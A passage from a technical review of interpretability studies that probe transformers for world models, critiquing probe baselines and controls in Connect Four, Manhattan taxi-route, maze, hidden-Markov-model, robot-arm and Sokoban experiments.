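With coordinates as input, the non-linear probe's error is 30 per cent lower than the linear probe's at layer 5 for the Q-learning games (327.2 against 467.2) and at layer 6 for tree search (0.0189 against 0.0269). Differences between the three transformers are far too small to explain this gap. The gap is almost zero at layer 1 and large at layer 2. For tree search with columns as input, it narrows from 0.0092 at layer 4 to 0.0066 at layer 8, because the linear probe keeps improving after the non-linear probe has levelled off.

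Chen and colleagues conclude from the gap that the parameters "may admit a non-linear representation". They also conclude that the activations contain information about the parameters, because every trained probe did much better than the random baseline.

### Whether the values are parameters

Chen and colleagues describe the transitions in Connect Four as deterministic: dropping a disc in a given column of a given board always leads to the same new board. The reward depends on the outcome of the game. The transitions and the reward rule are the same in every game. The probes' targets are the values that particular players assigned to their moves, so they are derived quantities, or estimates of them.

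The paper calls them parameters anyway, because all the randomness in the data comes from the players. Once a player has chosen a move, the next board and any final reward are certain. The paper argues that a transformer that accurately encodes the players' values therefore "effectively captures the transition dynamics", $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$.

But $P(s' \mid s,a)$ already takes the action as given. Replacing the players with others who prefer the edge of the board to the centre would leave it unchanged. What the players' values help to determine is the distribution of the next board when the action is not given:

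$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

A transformer that predicts the game record well has to approximate $P^\pi$. It could do so by encoding the policy and the rules separately, or by learning regularities that don't distinguish between the two.

The paper's terms fit better if the opponent is treated as part of one player's environment, so that the next state is the board after the opponent's reply. The Q-learning agents learned from transitions of this kind. On this reading, the opponent's policy is part of $P$, and the opponent's values help determine that policy. However, the paper does not define $P$ this way, and even on this reading its results concern one player's policy and do not show whether the transformer encodes the rule that discs fall.

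Different action values can also produce the same policy. To predict the players' moves, a transformer needs to represent only which column has the highest value. If the probes recover the sizes of the values, the transformer encodes more than its training task requires.

### How linear encodings could produce the gap

Inferring a non-linear encoding from the gap between linear and non-linear probes assumes that the non-linear probe did not compute the target itself and that the gap does not depend on the choice of labels. Several features of the Connect Four labels make these assumptions doubtful. The paper does not test the effects of these features, so the points below are inferences from its description of the data.

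A player cannot use a full column, and the researchers gave every such move a value of 0. Suppose the transformer encodes how good a disc in a column would be, $q$, along one direction, without regard to whether the column is full. Suppose it encodes along another direction a variable $f$ that is 1 if the column is full and 0 if not. For win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, the label is then

$$y = (1-f)\,q = \text{ReLU}(q - f)$$

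A single hidden unit computes this exactly. A linear probe can't, and if $q$ and $f$ vary independently, its smallest possible mean squared error is

$$\Pr(f=1)\,\Pr(f=0)\,\text{Var}(q)$$

The size of this error depends on how often columns are full. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes another collection of Connect Four games, with 110.5 million action values for 21.8 million positions. If each legal move has one value, about five of the seven columns were open on average. With two full columns in seven and a standard deviation of 0.2 for $q$, the error would be about 0.0082. The reported gap for tree search at layer 6 is 0.0080. The close match is partly luck, because the standard deviation is a guess and halving it would divide the error by four. Still, it shows that the zeros could account for the whole gap.

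The values also belong to the player to move. Let $u$ be the chance that the first player goes on to win after a disc in a certain column, and let $t$ be 1 on the first player's turns and −1 on the second's. Ignoring draws, the value for the player to move is

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + t\,(u - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If the transformer encodes $u$ and $t$ linearly, a linear probe for $q$ has the same problem as the linear probes for colour in Othello. But if the Connect Four transformers represent the board from the point of view of the player to move, as Othello-GPT does, the labels already match that representation and this problem matters little.

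In the Q-learning games, the labels also depend on which agent is playing. Nine pairs of agents supplied the data, and each agent had its own network, so the labels come from 18 value functions, all of which kept changing during play. Overestimation may have given some of them larger values than others. Suppose half of the agents output $u$ and the other half $3u$, where $u$ now denotes a shared value that averages zero. If the transformer linearly encodes both $u$ and the kind of agent that is playing, the best linear probe predicts $2u$ for every agent and has an R-squared of 0.8. A non-linear probe can combine the two variables and reach an R-squared of 1. Different agents could also value the same features of the board differently, which would widen the gap between the linear and non-linear probes.

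This can't be the only cause, because tree search involves no such agents and its relative gap is about as large. Full columns affect both sets of games, as does the more general problem that part of a move's value is easy to compute from the board.

The non-linear probe could predict the values in many tactical positions even if the transformer had encoded only the board. If the transformer encodes the contents of the board linearly, a single hidden unit in the probe can detect three discs of the same player in a given line, with the fourth cell empty and supported from below. (Some direction in the activations has to stay constant to supply the unit's threshold.) Connect Four has 69 possible lines of four. The last cell to fill must be the top one in the 21 vertical lines, but it can be any of the four in the other 48. That makes 213 combinations of a line and its last cell for each player,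 or 426 for both. The probe has 512 hidden units, which is enough to detect every immediate win and every immediate threat.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation. Early positions recur from game to game, but the number of possible boards grows quickly. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, evaluated 184,275 positions after eight moves. The probes were trained on only about 543,000 examples from all stages of the game, so most later positions in the test data were probably new.

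### The random baseline

The comparison with random vectors seems decisive, since the linear probe's error for tree search at layer 6 is about 52 times smaller than the baseline. However, the probes in the paper have no constant term. Let $v$ be the seven values and $z$ the random vector. Because $z$ has mean zero and is independent of $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v - Wz \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wz \rVert^2$$

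and the best linear probe sets $W$ to zero. It predicts 0 for every move, and its error measures how large the values are, not how much they vary. If every win rate were 0.5, the baseline would have an error of 0.25 per column, and a network with a single activation that is always 1 would allow a perfect prediction. A probe can therefore beat this baseline without any information about the game.

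Chen and colleagues expected the random probes to learn the average of the data. The non-linear probe could come close, because its ReLU units never output negative values and many of them together can approximate a constant. For the Q-learning games, its baseline error is lower than the linear probe's (1224.5 against 1306.6). For tree search it is slightly higher, so gradient descent apparently did not find the constant approximation there.

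The tree-search baseline of 1.41 is also puzzling, because predicting 0 for a number between 0 and 1 gives a squared error of at most 1. The baseline may be a sum over the seven columns, which would make it 0.20 per column. The trained probes' errors are more likely to be averages. If each search starts afresh, 100 playouts over seven open columns provide about 14 per column, and a win rate estimated from 14 playouts has a variance of up to 0.018. No probe can predict that noise, but if the non-linear probe's error of 0.0189 were a sum, it would be only 0.0027 per column, well below that variance. The same correction cannot apply to the Q-learning baseline, because dividing 1306.6 by seven gives 187, which is less than the error of any probe trained on Q-learning values.

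Layer 1 is a better point of comparison. If a linear probe there does at least as well as predicting the average, the variance of the tree-search values is at least 0.0419. The R-squared at layer 6 is then at least 0.36 for the linear probe and 0.55 for the non-linear one. The same reasoning gives at least 0.12 and 0.38 for Q-learning at layer 5, with coordinates as input. So the later layers make information related to the values easier to read, though this may be only which columns are full and where the threats are.

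### Identifying the best move

Chen and colleagues also checked how often the column with the highest predicted value also had the highest true value. The table gives the percentage of errors at selected layers.

| Layer | Q-learning, coordinates: L | N | Q-learning, columns: L | N | Tree search, coordinates: L | N | Tree search, columns: L | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92 | 34.94 | 34.89 | 30.13 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
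| 2 | 40.70 | 43.98 | 37.85 | 36.82 | 7.33 | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 46.46 | 44.86 | 41.76 | 40.20 | 7.89 | 4.06 | 3.75 | 3.62 |
| 6 | 47.20 | 45.99 | 43.24 | 40.16 | 8.94 | 4.24 | 5.58 | 3.76 |
| 8 | 47.39 | 45.48 | 43.35 | 40.43 | 9.59 | 4.37 | 6.78 | 3.86 |
| Random vectors | 82.64 | 56.98 | 82.64 | 56.98 | 81.80 | 82.84 | 81.80 | 82.84 |

The trained probes again beat the random ones, which the paper presents as evidence that the activations contain information about the best move. But a linear probe that predicts 0 everywhere gives every column the same value, and choosing among seven columns at random gives an error of 86 per cent. Always choosing the most popular column would have been a stronger baseline.

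In every setting, the linear probe makes more best-move errors at layer 8 than at layer 1, even though its squared error is lower. A prediction with lower squared error can still pick the wrong move. In an example from the paper, the first two moves have true values of 0.9 and 0.7, and a probe predicts 0.7 and 0.8 for them and nearly correct values for the other moves. Its squared error is about a fifth of another prediction's, but it picks the wrong move and the other prediction picks the right one. Chen and colleagues suggest using rank-biased overlap, which compares the order of the moves and can put more weight on the top ones.

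This does not explain why both probes have an error of exactly 3.46 per cent at layer 1 for tree search, with either input. The probes seem to pick the same column every time. If that column were best in 96.54 per cent of the examples, always picking it would give this error, and probes at later layers would lose a little accuracy when they fitted the variation in the values.

This is impossible under the game's rules if the researchers sampled moves evenly. The tree-search players always play the column with the highest win rate, and a column holds six discs, so the same column can be best at most six times in a 20-move game. Real skill is not a convincing explanation either, because the layer 1 probes are typically wrong by about 0.2 per column and noise in the playouts should often reverse the order of two similar moves.

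The sampling or the labels therefore probably differ from the paper's description. For example, most of the sampled moves might come from the opening, or many positions might have tied values, with the code always choosing the same column among them. The code is public, so counting how often each column has the highest recorded value would be a simple check. The paper does not report how often the transformers predict the next move correctly, which would also help, because in the tree-search games this is the same task as identifying the best move.

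### Later work and a more decisive experiment

No follow-up or replication seems to have appeared. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists no later paper by Suwei Ma, one of the four researchers. In the closest later study, *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with GPT-2's architecture on over two million simulated poker hands and probed it for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. They also used probes without a constant term. The linear probe was about 80 per cent accurate and the non-linear one about 98 per cent.

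A similar objection applies to this gap. Whether two cards form a pair depends on their combination, so a non-linear probe could compute the rank from linearly encoded cards. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, where the activations are presumably closest to the input. Kamel and colleagues also trained a non-linear probe to predict the player's chance of winning, which is closer to an action value. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated chances, so its R-squared was at most 0.35.

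Researchers could resolve much of the uncertainty about Connect Four with the existing games and transformers. They could add a constant term to the probes, solve the linear regression exactly instead of by gradient descent, leave full columns out of the error, and report R-squared. They could also fit a separate linear probe for each player and, in the Q-learning games, for each pair of agents. If the linear probes then matched the non-linear ones, the earlier gap between them would have come from the labels.

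If a gap remained, the next step would be to decode the board and the player to move with linear probes, then train a non-linear probe on those decoded variables alone. If this second probe predicted the values as well as a non-linear probe on the full activations, there would be no need to suppose that the transformer encodes values at all. The Connect Four study also lacks a needed control, which is to probe an untrained transformer.

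Exact values would make better targets than the players' estimates. Böck computed an 89.6-gigabyte table giving the result of every Connect Four position under perfect play. Looking up the position after each legal move yields action values with no sampling noise and no dependence on the agents. Where the players misjudge a position, researchers could test whether the activations better predict the players' values or the exact ones. Positions with a distant win would be especially useful, because a probe with one hidden layer cannot search many moves ahead to compute the value itself. Without the table, Böck needed 128 seconds to confirm the first player's win from the empty board, even with an efficient search program.

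None of this would show whether a transformer encodes transition probabilities, because those probabilities don't vary. To test for such encoding, one could make discs sometimes slip into a neighbouring column, with a probability that differs from game to game, and probe for that probability. One could vary the reward just as easily, for instance by counting diagonal lines in only some games.

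## Transition structure in networks trained on one environment

A network's activations encode the transitions of a fixed environment if the code of a state, together with an action, determines the code of the next state. If $h(s)$ is the code for state $s$, and action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, a linear version of this relation is

$$M_a\,h(s) + b_a \approx h(s')$$

with one matrix $M_a$ and one offset $b_a$ for each action. In the corridor network whose only activation is the position, for example, a step right has $M_a = 1$ and $b_a = 1$.

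The relation has to hold for states that weren't used to fit $M_a$, because with enough activations a matrix can fit any layout, including a false one. Even if it holds for those states, the rule may come from the probe. The corridor network, for example, encodes only the position, and the probe adds 1 to it. A further test is to insert $h(s)$ into the network, supply the action and check whether the network itself produces $h(s')$. Researchers have run both tests on a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, after others had concluded from its outputs that it had no coherent map.

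### A map judged by its routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to predict the next direction in taxi rides written as lists of compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. At most one street leaves an intersection in each of eight directions, so the intersection and the direction together determine the next intersection. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination, the directions and an end marker, but not the intersections along the way.

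The researchers made three training sets: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy" shortest paths), and 91 million random walks. The networks trained on these sets all ranked a legal turn first almost every time. This is weak evidence that they learned a map. The researchers illustrate why with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random, without seeing the board, would pick a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

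Their stricter tests compare longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward routes. The compression test samples 30 continuations after one of these routes, and the pair passes only if the network gives every turn in all of them a probability above 0.01 after the other route. The distinction test takes two different states and looks for continuations possible from one but not the other. For this test, precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

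| Training data | Legal next turn | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. Lowering the probability threshold to one in a million raises its compression score to 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11 because the network assigns nearly every turn at least that probability.

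Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and added a false street only when a route could not follow the real ones. The resulting map had streets that ran in the wrong direction and would have needed flyovers across other streets. Occasional random errors would not have produced this map, because when the researchers randomly relabelled turns in correct routes at the network's own error rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

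The network also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid. The shortest-path networks produced no valid routes even with only half of their turns replaced.

In the same tests, Othello-GPT scored 0.98 for compression when trained on random games and 0.00 when trained on championship games. In both domains, networks trained on random behaviour recovered more of the structure, perhaps because random behaviour leads to situations that good players and drivers avoid.

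### The map in the activations

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the random-walk network, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. They averaged the activations over many visits to each of 4,516 intersections and subtracted the overall average, which gave one code per intersection. On new rides, the intersection whose average was nearest to the layer 18 activations $h$ was the correct one 99.7 per cent of the time. This readout is linear, because the squared distance from $h$ to an average $c$ is $\lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,c \cdot h + \lVert c \rVert^2$ and the first term is the same for every intersection.

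A linear regression on the layer 6 codes also predicts the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections, with an R-squared of 0.988. On an untrained network, it still reaches 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, probably because neighbouring intersections lie on many of the same rides, so their average codes include the random embeddings of the same origins and destinations.

These results don't show that the network encodes where the streets lead. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues trained eight linear probes, one for each direction. Each probe uses the activations during a ride to predict the code of the intersection that a turn in its direction would reach, whether or not the taxi takes that turn. They tested the probes on a held-out quarter of the starting intersections, matching each prediction to the closest of all 4,516 codes. The match was correct for 89.2 per cent of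 113,998 queries about legal turns, compared with 0.03 per cent after they shuffled the targets.

Testing on held-out intersections is important because each probe could nearly memorize the answers for the intersections it trains on. Each direction has about 1,230 streets on average, so a probe trains on roughly 920 starting intersections, with 1,600 activations as input.

The probe seems to use more detailed information in the codes than the taxi's coordinates. The decoded coordinates do not seem precise enough for the probe to succeed by adding a typical step north or east to them. Their R-squared of 0.988 leaves a typical error of 11 per cent of the standard deviation, which amounts to several blocks in a borough over 20 kilometres long. The probe may still combine the more detailed information in a way that the network does not.

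The steering test removes this doubt because it uses no trained transition probe. The researchers gave the network a four-token prompt ending in a turn, replaced the activations at the first three tokens with averages, and added the code of one intersection at the third. They then ranked intersections by how much their codes grew at the turn token. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. For those streets, the network itself computes the next position from the current position and the turn, so its weights must contain the transition.

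The network also seems to work this way during ordinary rides. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the position codes from earlier tokens lowered the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the average effect of each earlier turn lowered it only to 99.0 per cent. The network therefore relies on its recent positions rather than recomputing the whole route from the list of turns.

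Beckmann and colleagues repeated the tests on the two shortest-path networks and on two smaller random-walk networks, one of which was also trained to predict its own next activations. The steering procedures differ slightly from those in the main experiment, and all scores are percentages.

| Network | Current intersection, held-out | Next intersection, held-out | Steering, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
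| Shortest paths | 50.3 | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 33.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Random walks | 99.3 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| Random walks, smaller | over 99 | 81.9 | 39.7 |
| Random walks, smaller, extra objective | over 99 | 94.8 | 17.5 |

Testing a probe only on familiar states can hide how poorly it generalises to new ones, as the shortest-path networks show. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe named the current intersection correctly in 91 per cent of cases for the first of these networks, but its training data covered the same intersections. A probe tested on held-out intersections was right only half the time, although the two probes also differ in design and layer.

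The two tests of the streets give conflicting results for the smaller random-walk networks. The network with the extra objective has the best probe score of any network but a poor steering score. In a separate run without that objective, the probe score rose from 72.4 to 82.6 per cent between 30,000 and 300,000 training steps, while the steering score fell from 59.3 to 32.2 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the artificial prompt causes the low steering scores, because it supplies one earlier position where the network normally uses several. They regard successful steering as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a network encodes the streets. Alternatively, the probes may find regularities in the codes that these networks do not use to update their position.

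The street probe also lacks an untrained-network control. It scores 1.6 per cent on an early version of the separately trained network, saved after 200 steps. But a probe for the current intersection scores just 2.2 per cent on that version, so the low street score may only mean that probes could not yet read the position.

### The goal, and why the routes go wrong

The network encodes the direction of the destination on a circle. Beckmann and colleagues sorted activations into 16 compass bins and took the average activation $\mu_b$ for each bin $b$, after removing the average for each intersection. With $\theta_b$ for the direction at the centre of the bin, two weighted sums give the plane of the circle:

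$$v_{\cos} = \sum_b \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_b \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b$$

The angle in this plane predicts the direction of the destination with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When the researchers removed the plane from the activations, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent, but 99.5 per cent of turns were still legal. The network therefore encodes the streets and the destination largely separately.

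According to the researchers, superposition causes the incoherent routes. Ninety per cent of the variance in the 4,516 codes lies in 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees. If the signal for the true intersection is weak, interference can make another intersection's code the strongest, and the network may then predict a turn that is legal only at that other intersection.

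Most such mistakes do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. When the researchers grouped intersections by their legal turns, 91 per cent of the codes were closest to the average of their own group. So when the network mistakes one intersection for another, the two often allow the same turns, and the network can recover its position from earlier tokens.

Vafa and colleagues' tests make harmful slips more common. Their map used pairs of intersections a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training rides. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the test rides, but they account for 57.4 per cent of the rides that leave the map. Removing the interference from the position code eliminated 63 to 90 per cent of the probability on illegal turns, depending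 on the type of failure.

Slips of this kind may also explain why Vafa and colleagues got a cleaner map from random relabelling. A relabelled route still continues from the right place after the error, but after a slip the network may continue as if the taxi were somewhere else.

The compression test is very sensitive to such errors. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the correct shared intersection at the end of every route in 146 pairs, although 94 of those pairs failed the test. In another experiment, they changed only the destination, and the score fell from 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away to 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away. Continuations to the most distant destinations have a median length of 85 turns, so 30 of them contain about 2,550 turns. If errors were independent, an error rate of about one in 1,400 turns would be enough to produce a score of 0.167.

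The dispute is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say a network recovers a world model if it accepts exactly the sequences that the environment allows. The random-walk network fails that test regardless of what its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues show that its activations can still encode positions and most streets accurately. The two studies agree about the shortest-path networks, because neither the outputs nor the activations show a good map.

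It is still unclear whether position errors explain all of the random-walk network's failures. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the correct position code after every turn. The share of test rides that stayed on the map rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. Many failures on the last two tests remained, so either the correction at a single layer was too weak or something else is wrong as well. Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

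### Connections in a maze

Manhattan's map is the same on every ride, so a network can store it in its weights. Maze-solving transformers receive a new map with each input, as a list of connected cells, and have to hold it in their activations. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) tests for this map in the residual stream at just one token, which marks the start of the path. A separate linear probe for each side of each cell predicts whether there is a wall there, so a six-by-six maze needs 144 probes at each layer. In the network that solved mazes best, the most accurate probes were already at the second layer.

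The connections differ from maze to maze, so a probe cannot succeed by storing them. But the prompt states them, so the network only has to gather them in one place. In the text task REPLACE, by contrast, most information about object locations stayed at the tokens that mentioned the objects. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), which reviews the maze studies, describes "adjacency heads", attention heads that follow the maze's layout. An untrained network would be a useful control, since even random attention mixes some of the list into later tokens. This mixture might, for example, show how often a cell appears in the list, and a cell that appears only once has only one opening.

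*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual maze connections, such as the one between cells (4,4) and (4,5). In one of its networks, one feature appears for all connections, and another combines with it to identify a particular connection. If a connection is present only when both features are active, its presence depends on their product, and a linear probe could miss some of that information.

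### Hidden states and belief states

In Manhattan and in the mazes, the input determines the current state exactly. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), an observer sees only symbols that give uncertain evidence about the state. State $i$ emits symbol $x$ with probability $E_{ix}$, and the process then moves to state $j$ with probability $T_{ij}$. An MDP with a fixed policy looks the same to an observer who cannot see its states.

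The best summary of the symbols so far is the belief state, which is a list of the probabilities of each hidden state. If the belief before a symbol is $b$, Bayes' rule gives the belief after it, and multiplying by the transition matrix gives the belief for the next step:

$$b^+_i = \frac{b_i\,E_{ix}}{\sum_j b_j\,E_{jx}}, \qquad b^{\text{next}} = b^+\,T$$

If a process has four equally likely states, which emit the first of six symbols with probabilities 0.78, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.10, seeing that symbol raises the probability of state 1 from 0.25 to 0.83. If state 1 persists with probability 0.7 and the other transitions are those of the benchmark described below, the belief about the next state is 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. With emission probabilities of 0.24, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.18 instead, seeing the symbol would raise the probability of state 1 only to 0.35.

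The correct probabilities for the next symbol are $bE$. If the rows of $E$ are linearly independent, as they are in the benchmark, these probabilities determine the belief $b$, so a network that predicts perfectly must contain the belief in some form. That form need not be linear, because a transformer's last activations linearly encode the logits, not the probabilities. In *Grid-World Representations in Transformers Reflect Predictive Geometry*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) also start from the idea that an environment's structure shapes the geometry of a predictor's probabilities.

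Adam Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers encode belief states linearly in their residual streams. A belief about three hidden states, for example, is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In a linear encoding, the activations contain a flat, possibly stretched copy of that triangle, and each sequence of symbols maps to the point for the belief it implies. Updating the belief requires $T$, so a network that tracks the belief accurately must apply $T$ or something equivalent. But because $T$ never changes, the network can keep it in the weights, and the belief probe does not find it.

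### Belief probes and their controls

The controls in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) limit what belief probes can establish. Abdullah X trained 15 small transformers, each with two layers and 64 activations per layer, on HMMs with four hidden states and six symbols. The HMMs all have the same transition matrix, but the symbols usually identify the state in the easy setting and barely do in the hard one. Every network came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible prediction loss.

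Linear probes then predicted the exact belief from the activations. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ and are zero when the distributions are identical.

| Setting | R-squared, trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
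| Hard | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.000401 |

Probes on untrained networks about match the R-squared of 0.925, and probes that receive only the last four symbols exceed it, probably because recent symbols are easy to access. In the hard setting, each symbol multiplies the probabilities of the states by similar factors, so both the belief and its logarithm are close to a sum of separate contributions from recent symbols, which a linear probe can add itself. For processes this simple, an accurate linear belief probe therefore does not show that training created the encoding, though these results do not refute Shai and colleagues' finding.

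Abdullah X also tried to recover the transition matrix. He sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often one cluster followed another on new sequences. He measured the error in the recovered matrix as the average KL divergence between its rows and those of the true matrix.

| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
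| Trained networks | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained networks | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Training clearly helps only in the medium setting. In the easy setting, the untrained networks recover the transitions nearly as well as the trained ones, and in the hard setting, the trained networks do no better than random states. A second transition matrix gave the same decline from easy to hard, though that experiment compared the trained networks only with shuffled and random states.

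The method tests how well the activations track the hidden state, so even its success in the medium setting is not direct evidence that they encode $T$. If the clusters identified the hidden states perfectly, counting transitions between them would recover $T$ whether or not the network contained it, because the process itself moves from state to state. An error of zero is also unrealistic, since even the exact belief identifies the right state only 56 per cent of the time in the easy setting.

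An intervention gives more direct evidence that the clusters affect the network's output. Abdullah X replaced the activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen state and compared the output with that state's symbol probabilities. In the medium setting, this lowered the divergence from 0.385 to 0.188, while the average for a wrong state gave 0.394. In the hard setting, the right and wrong averages gave almost the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

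### Predicting changes in a robot's images

Real robots do not come with a list of states or a transition matrix, so researchers have to choose a substitute. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with 7 billion weights that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, and was trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all parts of the image at time $t$ to get a vector $e_t$, then trained probes to predict the change over the next $K$ steps, $e_{t+K} - e_t$, from the model's activations at time $t$. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in four groups. The table gives the R-squared of the best probe on test data.

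| Steps ahead | Long tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

All 123 probes with a positive R-squared passed a test against shuffled labels. Molinari and colleagues also trained probes on the image embeddings alone as a stronger baseline. The best probe with access to activations beat the best embedding probe in all 16 cases. They conclude that the model has learned a world model, even though nobody trained it to predict what happens next.

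Part of the rise in the scores with $K$ would occur without any information about the robot. Suppose one entry of the embedding has a constant variance, and its values at times $t$ and $t+K$ have correlation $r$. The best linear prediction of the change from the current value alone then has

$$R^2 = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2(1-r)} = \frac{1-r}{2}$$

Unusually high values tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise. The R-squared is 0.1 when $r = 0.8$ and 0.5 when $r = 0$. Molinari and colleagues found that the embeddings become less similar as $K$ grows, so this effect should grow too. They attribute the rising scores to a stronger signal relative to noise. The scores at 30 steps exceed 0.5, so the effect probably does not fully explain them, but shuffling the labels cannot measure how much the effect contributes.

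The embedding probes benefit from the same effect, so they are the better comparison, but this comparison still gives the activations an advantage. In 12 of the 16 cases, the best probe received both the activations and the embeddings, and the researchers chose it from several layers. The activations also reflect the instruction and help determine the arm's next movement. They could therefore predict the coming images better by encoding what the arm is about to do, without encoding its effects. A baseline that combined the embeddings with the chosen action would help to show whether the activations also encode those effects.

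The probes' target is closer to the transitions under the model's own policy, $P^\pi(s' \mid s)$, than to $P(s' \mid s,a)$, because the probes never have to predict what would have happened after a different movement. The probes for Manhattan did have to predict this, for turns that the taxi did not take.

Linear probes had a higher R-squared than non-linear probes in 42 of 48 comparisons, and non-linear probes never did significantly better. This is consistent with a linear encoding, but Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that 400 episodes may have been too few for the larger probes.

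Recovering the action from a change of state would test $P(s' \mid s,a)$ more directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ATM*, using models trained to predict the next state's code from the current code and the action. They train one probe to recover the action from pairs of real codes and another from a real code and the model's prediction, then test each probe on the other kind of pair. A model's predictions can contain traces of the input action that make it easy to decode, and a probe that relies on those traces may fail on real transitions. Across three planning tasks, how well actions could be recovered from real transitions predicted a model's planning success much better than its prediction error did.

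## Value, goals and reward in trained agents

Knowing where each action leads is not enough to choose between actions. An agent also needs a measure of how good the outcomes are, or a policy that training has already adjusted to favour the good ones. Many agents have a critic, which estimates state values to help train the policy. It can be a separate network or an extra output of the policy's network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual critic for a language model as one linear layer on top of the activations $h_t$:

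$$V(s_t) = w \cdot h_t + b$$

The architecture alone guarantees that a linear probe on $h_t$ can recover this output, as it does for action values computed by a linear last layer. Some critics add a small hidden layer, and the guarantee then applies only to that layer's activations. It is less clear whether values are linearly decodable from earlier layers, from a separate policy network, or from a model not trained to estimate value.

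### Value in a Sokoban agent

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to predict the output of an agent's critic from its recurrent layers. The agent has three of these layers, which it runs three times before each move, and each layer stores 64 numbers for every square of a ten-by-ten board. A hidden layer of 256 units lies between the recurrent layers and the critic's output, so the architecture does not guarantee that a linear probe will work. The R-squared depended on the layer and on how much of the board the probe could read.

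| Input to the linear probe | Lowest layer score | Highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.410 | 0.792 |
| Activations averaged over all squares | 0.952 | 0.995 |
| Activations at all squares | 0.977 | 0.997 |

Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the two better probes indirectly count the squares that the agent will step on. Each step costs 0.1, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, and solving the level earns another 10. If one box remains and the agent places it on step $T$ from now, the value is

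$$V = 11\,\gamma^{T-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With the agent's discount factor of 0.97, this is 7.5 for $T = 10$, 2.6 for $T = 30$ and −0.1 for $T = 50$. The length of the remaining route therefore largely determines the value.

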